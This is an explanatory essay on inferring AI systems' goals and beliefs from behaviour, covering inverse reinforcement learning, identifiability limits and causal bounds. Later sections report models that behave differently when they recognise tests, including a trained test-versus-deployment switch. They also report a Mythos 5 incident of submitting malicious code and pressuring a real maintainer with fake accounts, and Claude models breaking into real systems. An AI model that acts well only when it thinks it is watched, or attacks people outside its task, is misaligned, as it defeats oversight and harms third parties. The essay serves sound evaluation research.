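The auditor could try to tell these robots apart by swapping the directions, so that turning left became the bet on more than k successes. A robot that overestimated its grip would now turn left too often, while the faulty robot would still favour the right. But this test works only if the robot is trying to achieve the goals it receives. If it also cares about something else, such as looking capable, it might bet on more successes whichever way it had to turn, and the auditor would again mistake a preference for a belief.

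## What does behaviour reveal about a system's goals?

The methods for recovering a world model worked because the auditor had set the system's goals. Often, though, the auditor knows the environment but not what the system is trying to achieve in it.

A *reward function* R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step, where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The usual theory assumes that the system maximises its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away counting for γᵗ of its value, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and looks for reward functions that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, but Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had already developed very similar methods to infer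 people's preferences from their choices. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh distance against traffic, hills and scenery.

If the reward is the same at every step, all policies earn the same total and are all optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. In a signature table with reward functions as rows and policies as columns, the constant reward has a tick in every column and dominates every other row. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a method that always recognised indifferent agents, those whose reward is constant, would have to be wrong about some others, because an indifferent agent may act exactly like one with a goal. Amin and Singh require a method to be right only about agents that aren't indifferent.

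We can refute indifference if we assume that a system sometimes takes each of the actions it considers best. An indifferent mouse considers all actions equally good, so it would sometimes take each of them. A mouse that always goes to the cheese must therefore care about something.

Even then, some differences between reward functions don't affect behaviour. Adding the same number to every reward or doubling them all leaves the best choices unchanged. Amin and Singh remove this ambiguity by rescaling rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0.

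### Potential shaping

A less obvious change can make a reward function look like a different goal. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with Φ = 0 for states that end the task, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the system passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step is discounted by γ, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do the terms for every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, because the last term is zero if the task ends and shrinks to zero if it doesn't. The totals for all paths from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. The change from R to R′ is called *potential shaping*.

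Suppose a robot can go straight to a depot or first collect a parcel from a shelf. Its discount factor is 0.5. We set Φ = 10 for the shelf and 0 for the start and the depot.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start → depot | 4 | 4 |
| Start → shelf | 0 | 5 |
| Waiting at the shelf | 0 | −5 |
| Shelf → depot with the parcel | 10 | 0 |

Going straight to the depot is worth 4 under both functions. Going via the shelf is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the original function and 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 under the shaped one. Under both functions, waiting one step at the shelf before delivering is 5 points worse than delivering at once. So the robot collects the parcel and delivers it immediately, whichever function it has.

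An engineer who read the first column would say that the robot wants to deliver parcels, while one who read the second would say that it likes collecting them and dislikes standing around. The shaped function only gives the reward for delivery in advance, but the two functions lead to different behaviour if the robot discounts future rewards more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.3, the route by the shelf is worth 3 under the original function and 5 under the shaped one, so only a robot with the shaped function would still collect the parcel.

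Rawat and Rust give an extreme case for systems that choose at random with known probabilities. Setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability fits the behaviour perfectly. This amounts to claiming that the system likes doing whatever it does, yet the resulting reward function differs from the true one only by potential shaping.

### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each kind of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. Reward functions that give the same output belong to the same class, because the observer cannot tell them apart using that kind of data. More informative data divide reward functions into finer classes.

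| Data | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann policy | potential shaping, and redistribution among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and changes to steps the system can't reach |
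| Noisy comparisons of runs and parts of runs | changes to impossible steps |

For optimal actions, a second reward function R₂ belongs to the same class as R₁ if and only if we can assign each state s a number Ψ(s) such that the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action a that is optimal in s under R₁, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ(s) is then the highest total discounted reward the system can expect from s under R₂.

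A *Boltzmann policy* chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. It takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β makes mistakes rarer. With β = 1, the robot at the start has options worth 5 and 4 and chooses the better one, the shelf, 73% of the time. If delivering the parcel gave a reward of 20 instead of 10, the options would be worth 10 and 4, and the robot would choose the shelf 99.8% of the time. An optimal robot would choose the shelf every time in both cases, so this choice would not help an observer tell the two rewards apart. With a Boltzmann policy, the observer has to know β to infer the size of the rewards, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

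Redistribution among outcomes changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps the action's expected reward the same. If a grip succeeds half the time, a robot that gets 10 for success and 0 for failure makes the same choices as one that gets 5 either way.

Reward functions in the same Boltzmann class rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Reward functions in the same class for optimal actions have the same best policies but may rank the others differently. An auditor who has only seen a system act optimally may therefore be unable to tell which of two failures the system's reward function ranks lower.

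In the last two rows of the table, a judge who has the reward function compares recordings. The judge more often prefers the one with the higher total reward, and the odds depend on the difference between the totals. Comparisons of whole runs can't separate the robot's two reward functions, because each run has the same total under both. If the judge also compares parts of runs, comparing "walks to the shelf" with "takes the parcel to the depot" separates them, because the second part earns 10 points more than the first under the original function but 5 points less under the shaped one.

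A judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge always ranks A above B and B above C. We can't tell whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C, so we can't predict whether the judge would take B over a coin flip between A and C. But if a noisy judge with β = 1 prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, the differences in reward are about 1 and 3. If C is worth 0, then B is worth 3 and A is worth 4, so B is better than the coin flip, which is worth 2 on average. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the mistakes following the assumed formula exactly.

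### Several environments

An observer can also narrow down the goals that fit a system's behaviour by changing its environment. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid maze that always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the route. Observing the agent in more mazes can separate these hypotheses. In one maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

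They also tested how much a single maze reveals. In each 10×10 grid, one square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of 1,300 single-maze versions of the standard method misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

If the experimenter can build any environment on a fixed set of states, very few experiments are enough to estimate the agent's reward for every state. The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament to find the best state, pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the paired state. A second tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches, and those odds give the state's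 reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A single environment can include the gambles for all the states. With 1,024 states, ten rounds find the best state, ten find the worst, and seven more determine all the other rewards to within 0.01.

Amin and Singh don't consider such complete control realistic. The agent would also have to act optimally in 27 very strange environments. But Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them.

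In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. The researchers knew the training reward, but the training levels didn't vary enough to determine which goal the agents would learn.

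Moving the coin distinguishes these two goals but not others. An agent whose goal is to reach the end wall and one whose goal is to keep moving right would both run past the coin. To tell those agents apart, the researchers would need a level where the end wall is not on the right.

### Wrong assumptions about how a system chooses

An observer who infers a reward function from behaviour must assume how rewards lead to behaviour, for example by the Boltzmann formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how wrong this assumption can be before the conclusions fail.

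An observer who wrongly assumes that a system follows the Boltzmann rule will still infer a reward function with the correct optimal policies if the system's actual rule gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal choices can't be wrong about the system's rule at all.

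Under any of the standard assumptions, inferring a system's goals from its behaviour can fail if the discount factor is even slightly wrong. Suppose we give the delivery robot a third reward function by setting Φ = −1,000 for the shelf. The reward is now −500 for walking to the shelf and 1,010 for delivering the parcel. At a discount factor of 0.5, the total is −500 + 505 = 5, the same as before, so the robot behaves as it did with the original function. At 0.49, the total falls to −5.1 and the robot should go straight to the depot, whereas under the original function it should still go to the shelf.

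An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.49 when it is 0.5 sees these two robots behave identically and so draws the same conclusion about both. That conclusion can't be close to the truth for both. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 and prove that the worst-case error is at least 0.5, however small the mistake about the discount factor.

The same holds for mistakes about the effects of actions. If a grip succeeds half the time, a reward of 1,000,005 for success and −999,995 for failure averages 5, as does a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. If the grip really succeeds 51% of the time, the first average rises to 20,005 and the second only to 5.1.

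These are worst cases, and they use strange reward functions. An observer with good reason to rule out such extreme values could do much better, but that reason would have to come from something other than the behaviour.

Some systems don't have a constant discount factor. Psychologists often describe people as discounting *hyperbolically*, for example by weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, enjoying the benefits has 30, and going home has 0.

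Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. What the person does depends on how they handle this conflict:

- A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises.
- A *naive* person buys the membership and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys it.

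An observer who assumed a constant discount factor would conclude from the naive person's behaviour that buying memberships is enjoyable in itself, or at least costs nothing. Knowing the correct discounting rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of all three types in tasks that always end. They prove that, in nearly all such tasks, the same behaviour fits reward functions that would lead a consistent planner to different policies. So we generally can't tell from a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour what someone with the same rewards and a constant discount factor should do.

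### When beliefs are unknown too

So far the observer has known what the system believes about its environment. Without that knowledge, the system's beliefs and goals can stand in for each other. Suppose an assistant decides each morning whether its owner should carry an umbrella, and it always says yes. Here are two possible explanations:

| Belief about rain | Choice | Payoff in rain | Payoff if dry | Expected payoff |
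|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | carry | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 50% | don't carry | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | carry | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | don't carry | 0 | 25 | 5 |

Only the product of probability and payoff affects the choice. Carrying in the rain contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 under the first explanation and 0.8 × 5 = 4 under the second, and the other products also match. We could construct a matching explanation for any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1. Observing other decisions that depend on the weather wouldn't help us tell these explanations apart, because we could rescale their payoffs in the same way.

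Savage's method of deriving beliefs from preferences seems to avoid this problem. In effect, we ask whether the assistant would rather win a prize if it rains or win the same prize if it stays dry. Indifference would imply that the assistant believes there is a 50% chance of rain, provided the prize is worth the same to it in either case.

Under the second explanation, a prize's value depends on the weather. Every payoff is 0.625 times as large in rain as under the first explanation, and 2.5 times as large in dry weather. A prize worth 10 under the first explanation would be worth 6.25 in rain and 25 in dry weather. The expected value is 5 both for a prize given only in rain (0.8 × 6.25) and for one given only in dry weather (0.2 × 25), so the assistant would be indifferent under this explanation too.

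Savage's axioms place testable conditions on choices. For example, an agent that prefers one prize to another in the rain must also prefer it in dry weather. But both explanations pass this test, because multiplying payoffs by a positive number doesn't change their order. We can exclude the 80% explanation only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility whatever the weather, and no choice between such bets could disprove that assumption.

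Rawat and Rust show that the problem is general, partly by counting parameters. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30 free probabilities, but a reward for each action in each state takes 40 numbers, and beliefs about where each action leads take another 360.

To infer goals from behaviour, economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, but this rules out mistaken beliefs. The alternative is to assume that the goal is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, that used the direction of their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also examines which world models, rather than which goals, fit an agent's behaviour.

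An auditor who can influence the assistant's beliefs could also distinguish the two sets of payoffs by giving it a forecast that it trusts completely. If the forecast gave a 50% chance of rain, an assistant with the first set would still recommend the umbrella, but one with the second set would switch to advising against it, because carrying the umbrella would be worth 7.5 and not carrying it 12.5. This works only if the assistant accepts the forecast, which it might not do if it suspected a test.

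### Goals and competence

The CoinRun agents may have run past the coin because they didn't want it, or because they wanted it but could recognise it only next to the end wall. Either kind of agent would behave in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never tell such explanations apart.

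"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. One possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, so it forms a compatible pair with any R. If we assume nothing about the planner, the behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible reward function.

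Three of the compatible pairs are particularly simple:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

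More generally, if a planner p with goal R fits the behaviour, so does a planner with the opposite goal, −R, that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it has. For example, a chess program that usually wins may be trying to win and doing it well, or trying to lose and doing it very badly.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, since a planner can ignore or invert the reward function in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem about corrupted rewards to show how much an assistant could lose because of this ambiguity. If a person's reward function is completely unknown, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

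Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't tell us which pair is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for π has a million bits. Any compatible pair contains enough information to compute π, so its program can't be much shorter than that. We can build each of the three simple pairs by adding a few lines of code to the program for π, so their programs are close to the minimum length. Reversing the goal and the planner also adds very little to the length of a pair's program.

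A sensible account of a human being probably also has to specify how strongly each bias acts, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's behaviour doesn't determine these details, so a sensible account contains information beyond π and has a longer program. They offer this last step only as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about what is rational.

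That step is less convincing for some artificial systems. The shortest program for a chess engine's moves may well be a search procedure applied to the goal of winning. The true pair of procedure and goal is then about as short as any other, and the alternatives may need a few more bits. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an alternative that needs ten more bits is about 1,000 times less probable than the true pair. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages the sensible pair would be by far the shortest, and there is no agreed standard for a reasonable language. They show only that simplicity fails to identify the sensible pair in languages that can express operations such as "reverse the goal" briefly, which includes most languages anyone would want to use.

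Another reply is that people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as approximately rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would be enough. One candidate is that agents are close to noisily rational, with mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise. Such assumptions may suit people better than AI systems, whose mistakes can be very different from ours.

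We could also try to learn the planner separately, in tasks where we know the goal, and then use it in tasks where we don't. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in two steps and met serious practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that the system plans in the same way in both kinds of task.

Two pairs that produce the same policy in every situation predict the same behaviour while the system is unchanged, but they can predict different behaviour once developers improve part of it. The CoinRun agent may run past the coin because it can't recognise the coin it is trying to get, or because its goal is to reach the end of the level. A better vision system would make it stop for the coin in the first case but not in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only observations of the policy, so it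 doesn't rule out an experiment like this, in which engineers replace one part of the agent and leave the rest alone.

### Goals of language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to the resulting models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls the learned reward function opaque and suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objectives implicit in the training.

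A language model's behaviour still leaves its reward function ambiguous. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, adding the same number to the rewards of all those answers changes none of the comparisons. The model should still give the same answer, but such data can't show whether it would rather receive one prompt than another. *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that earlier attempts to reconstruct language models' rewards treat all preference pairs alike, so infinitely many reward functions still fit the same behaviour. Its method instead uses failures as constraints on the reward function, which provably narrows the set of candidates. The narrower set can still contain very different goals, so an auditor would need to check whether the remaining candidates agree on the question at hand.

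Inferring a model's goals from its behaviour is also harder if the model can tell when it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent's policy doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. If a model recognises evaluations and the auditor can run only finitely many, behaviour may not be enough to identify its objective. For example, one model might always try to help the user, while another does so only when it believes it is being evaluated. Amin and Singh's remedy was to observe the agent in more environments, but that helps to tell these two models apart only if the auditor can find environments that the second doesn't recognise as tests.

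## Can past behaviour settle how a system will act in new situations?

A medical AI system has learned to choose between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its hospital has records of how patients fared under each. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level recorded as 1. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* uses an example like this to ask whether the records determine what the system will choose for these patients.

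The paper assumes that the system acts as if it had a causal model and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. A system is *grounded* in an environment if, for every decision it could take there, its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows. Its model can still be wrong about what would happen if something else in the environment changed. The system is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if at least one decision isn't the best choice under any model that fits the records, so we can rule that decision out. It is *strongly predictable* if we can rule out every decision but one in this way.

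Suppose patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Here are two models that the system might have:

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Treatments that work in training | With blood pressure fixed at 1, model A | With blood pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
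| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 | 0 |

Models A and B agree about everything in training, where treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Once the drug fixes blood pressure at 1, treatment 0 works for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80% in model A, but treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40% in model B. The system would choose treatment 1 if it had model A and treatment 0 if it had model B. The records can't show which model it has, as the causal hierarchy theorem leads us to expect.

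### When we can rule out a decision

The drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure was already 1, so every model that fits the records must make the same predictions for them. These patients are 40% of the total, and treatment 0 works for half of them while treatment 1 works for all of them. The other 60% could respond to either treatment in any way. With blood pressure fixed at 1, the overall success rate must therefore be between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0 and between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1.

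The *preference gap* is how much better the system expects one decision to do than another. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, it is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and for treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without any records, both minimums would be −1, so the records narrow the range. They don't rule out either treatment, because that would require the other treatment's minimum to be above zero.

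In general, we can rule out a decision exactly when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. Suppose each outcome is a success or a failure, and the system sees no other information before it chooses. If the change fixes a variable at the value z, we can rule out decision d\* in favour of d when

P(z and success, under d) + P(z and failure, under d\*) > 1.

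If the decision doesn't affect the variable, this requires z to have occurred in more than half of the training cases. Suppose 80% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 worked for 90% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 72% of all patients under the drug, and treatment 0 for at most 36%, so a grounded system would not choose treatment 0.

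The condition is harder to meet when the system looks at some context first. Suppose we ask only about a group that includes a tenth of the patients with a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates. The drug might change who belongs to the group, so we have to allow for the possibility that every patient whose blood pressure it alters ends up there. The worst case for treatment 1 then falls to 26% and the best case for treatment 0 rises to 77%, so we can no longer exclude treatment 0. If the group is defined by age, which the drug can't affect, we can do the original calculation within the group.

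These bounds come from the outcomes of each decision in training and the assumption that the system learned them, not from the particular choices the system made. They would be the same for any two grounded systems from the same hospital, even if one had model A and the other had model B. The hospital also needs records of both treatments, so a system that had always chosen treatment 1 would reveal nothing about what it expects from treatment 0.

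### More environments and vaguer changes

Training in more environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose a new situation fixes two variables, each of which independently had that value in 70% of training cases. Only 49% of training cases match on both, so we can't rule out any decision. If the system has also learned the outcomes of an experiment that fixed the first variable to the same value, 70% of the cases in that experiment match the new situation, and we may be able to rule out a decision.

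The bounds disappear if the system learns that something about blood pressure will change but not how. The researchers prove that every decision then remains possible, whatever the records contain. Data from the new setting can restore some information. If 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, the two minimum gaps for those patients are −0.55 and −1. The formula behind these figures doesn't always give the tightest possible bounds.

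Small errors in the system's model widen the bounds too. The researchers let each probability in the model differ from its true value by up to 0.1 and searched for the worst case by random sampling, which gave −0.55 and −0.88. Moving each relevant probability as far as the assumption allows gives the exact limits, −0.6 and −0.9.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The same paper examines what a system believes about the fairness of its decisions. Its definition compares the outcome for people in one group with the outcome the system thinks the same people would have had, after the same decision, if they had belonged to another group. The system "intends" to be fair if the difference is always zero.

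Suppose a recruitment system forwards applications to employers, and 70% of those with women's names lead to an interview. The records are compatible with any interview rate from 0% to 100% for the same applications under men's names. The gap, measured as the men's rate minus the women's, could therefore be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. In general, the range provably always spans 100 percentage points and includes zero, so we can never conclude from such records that a system intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

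This result applies to a system that is grounded in one environment where nobody has changed the attribute. An experiment could settle the question. Suppose half of the applications come from women, the applications with men's names have an 80% interview rate, and the overall rate is 78% when every application carries a man's name. The women's applications must then have a 76% rate under men's names, because the average of 76% and 80% is 78%. A system that had learned these results would believe in a gap of 6 points. But "intends" is a strange word for that gap, because it describes how employers treat names, and a system could know that employers discriminate without wanting them to.

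We can learn somewhat more from records about *counterfactual harm*, the share of people for whom a decision fails but a default decision would have worked. If the default works for a share p of people and the decision works for a share q, the harm is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. These bounds follow from the paper's definition. The paper's printed formula doesn't match that definition, because the formula implies that everyone is harmed when both decisions always work.

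With treatment 0 as the default, the harm from treatment 1 in the medical example is between 0 and 0.4. If we know that the treatments don't affect blood pressure, we can narrow this to between 0 and 0.2, because treatment 1 never failed for patients with a blood pressure of 1.

### The alignment verifiability theorem

The medical system might also behave differently when someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an *alignment hypothesis* as an account of how a system behaves in every possible interaction. An evaluation procedure covers only a finite set of interactions. A hypothesis is *verifiable* under the procedure if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for all the test results.

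A system is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether the system is being tested. The signal could be a phrase in the instructions or the colour of a wall, and the system needn't understand what the signal means.

The theorem has three premises:

- the evaluator observes only finitely many possible interactions;
- the hypotheses under consideration include some on which the system responds to signs of a test;
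- two of the hypotheses agree about every tested interaction but disagree about others.

The paper concludes that no result of the procedure can tell those two hypotheses apart. In the proof, the probability of each test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses, averaged over the signals the system might receive. The system responds the same way in tests under both hypotheses, so every record has the same probability under both.

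The first premise is true of any real evaluation, but finite testing can be enough if we consider few enough hypotheses, as it was for restartable machines with a known limit on their number of states.

The proof never uses the second premise. A model that doesn't respond to signs of a test might still behave well in English and badly in a language that nobody tested. The proof rests entirely on the third premise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The practical question is whether we have good reason to exclude every such pair of hypotheses for the system we are studying.

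Santos-Grueiro uses a simulated grid with lava to show how two agents could behave alike in tests but differently in deployment. Blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge across the lava in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent's policy was to always avoid the lava, while the other's was to take a shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

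Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output "refuse" after one set of instructions signalling a test and "comply" after another signalling deployment. It did so perfectly on new prompts with the original instructions. With reworded instructions, the model gave no valid answer in about two thirds of 2,880 cases. It output "refuse" in 458 of the 1,440 cases meant to signal a test and in 501 of the 1,440 meant to signal deployment, so it no longer distinguished the two.

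This experiment shows that ordinary training can create a switch, but not that one will appear when nobody trains for it. The failure under rewording is mildly encouraging for auditors, because varying the tests may expose a crude switch. However, a more capable model could learn a switch that responds to the meaning of the instructions.

### Did newer models improve, or recognise the tests?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting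 incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and what reasons appeared in the model's written reasoning when it didn't.

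| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
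| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling or unable to attack.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much better at recognising the tests. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning whether it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer models did both more often. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the fall in attacks to better alignment.

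| Explanation | Tests the model recognises | Tests it doesn't recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Better disposition | few attacks | few attacks |
| Recognition alone | few attacks | as many attacks as before |

We need results from the last column to separate the explanations. The researchers had the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, but they point out that both come from the models themselves and are hard to verify. A model may recognise a test without writing that down. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't wouldn't separate the explanations either, because an odd detail in the scenario might both make the model suspect a test and make an attack look less promising. A better experiment would change only the clues that reveal the test.

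Test recognition alone is a plausible explanation for the newer models' few attacks only if it was almost perfect. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, like Mythos 5. It made one attempt in 300 runs, so it must have recognised the test in all but about one run in 200. If it had recognised 80% of the tests, we would expect about 36 attempts. If the newer models were also less disposed to attack, their recognition could have been much less accurate.

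A low rate in one set of tests may also be a poor guide to the rate in another. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a separate Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The two assessments don't contradict each other, because they used different scenarios and counted different actions, and both found an improvement. But an auditor who had seen only the 0.3% figure would have badly underestimated the risk in the other simulation.

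Recognition can also have the opposite effect, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be an overestimate. But models can be wrong about whether their targets are simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

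A model's statements about an attack don't reliably predict whether it will carry one out. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. Yet when they let it resume the task with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. After they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

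### Excluding specific dangerous actions

The verifiability theorem does not rule out narrower conclusions than "this system is aligned". A single attack refutes the claim that a model never attacks strangers, whatever the model believed about its situation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

Good behaviour in tests can support statistical conclusions if the tests are a random sample of real situations and the system can't tell them apart from real use. If a system would take a dangerous action in 1% of situations, 299 random tests would have a 95% chance of revealing it. For an action it would take in one in a million situations, the same chance would require about three million tests.

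Santos-Grueiro also limits how much behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, and let I be the information, in natural units, that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If tests and deployment are equally likely, then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the best possible guesser, shown everything the system sees, could identify tests only 55% of the time, V would be at most 10 percentage points, which is still too much for an action that must never happen. An auditor can train a classifier to look for differences, but if it finds none, a more capable system might still find some.

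Varying the tests makes them harder to recognise and can reveal which cues affect a system's behaviour. Removing the guardrails from half of the lava tests would have exposed the second agent almost immediately. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company, so that its tests look more like real deployment. The most dangerous situations may be the hardest to simulate convincingly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an Anthropic finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown.

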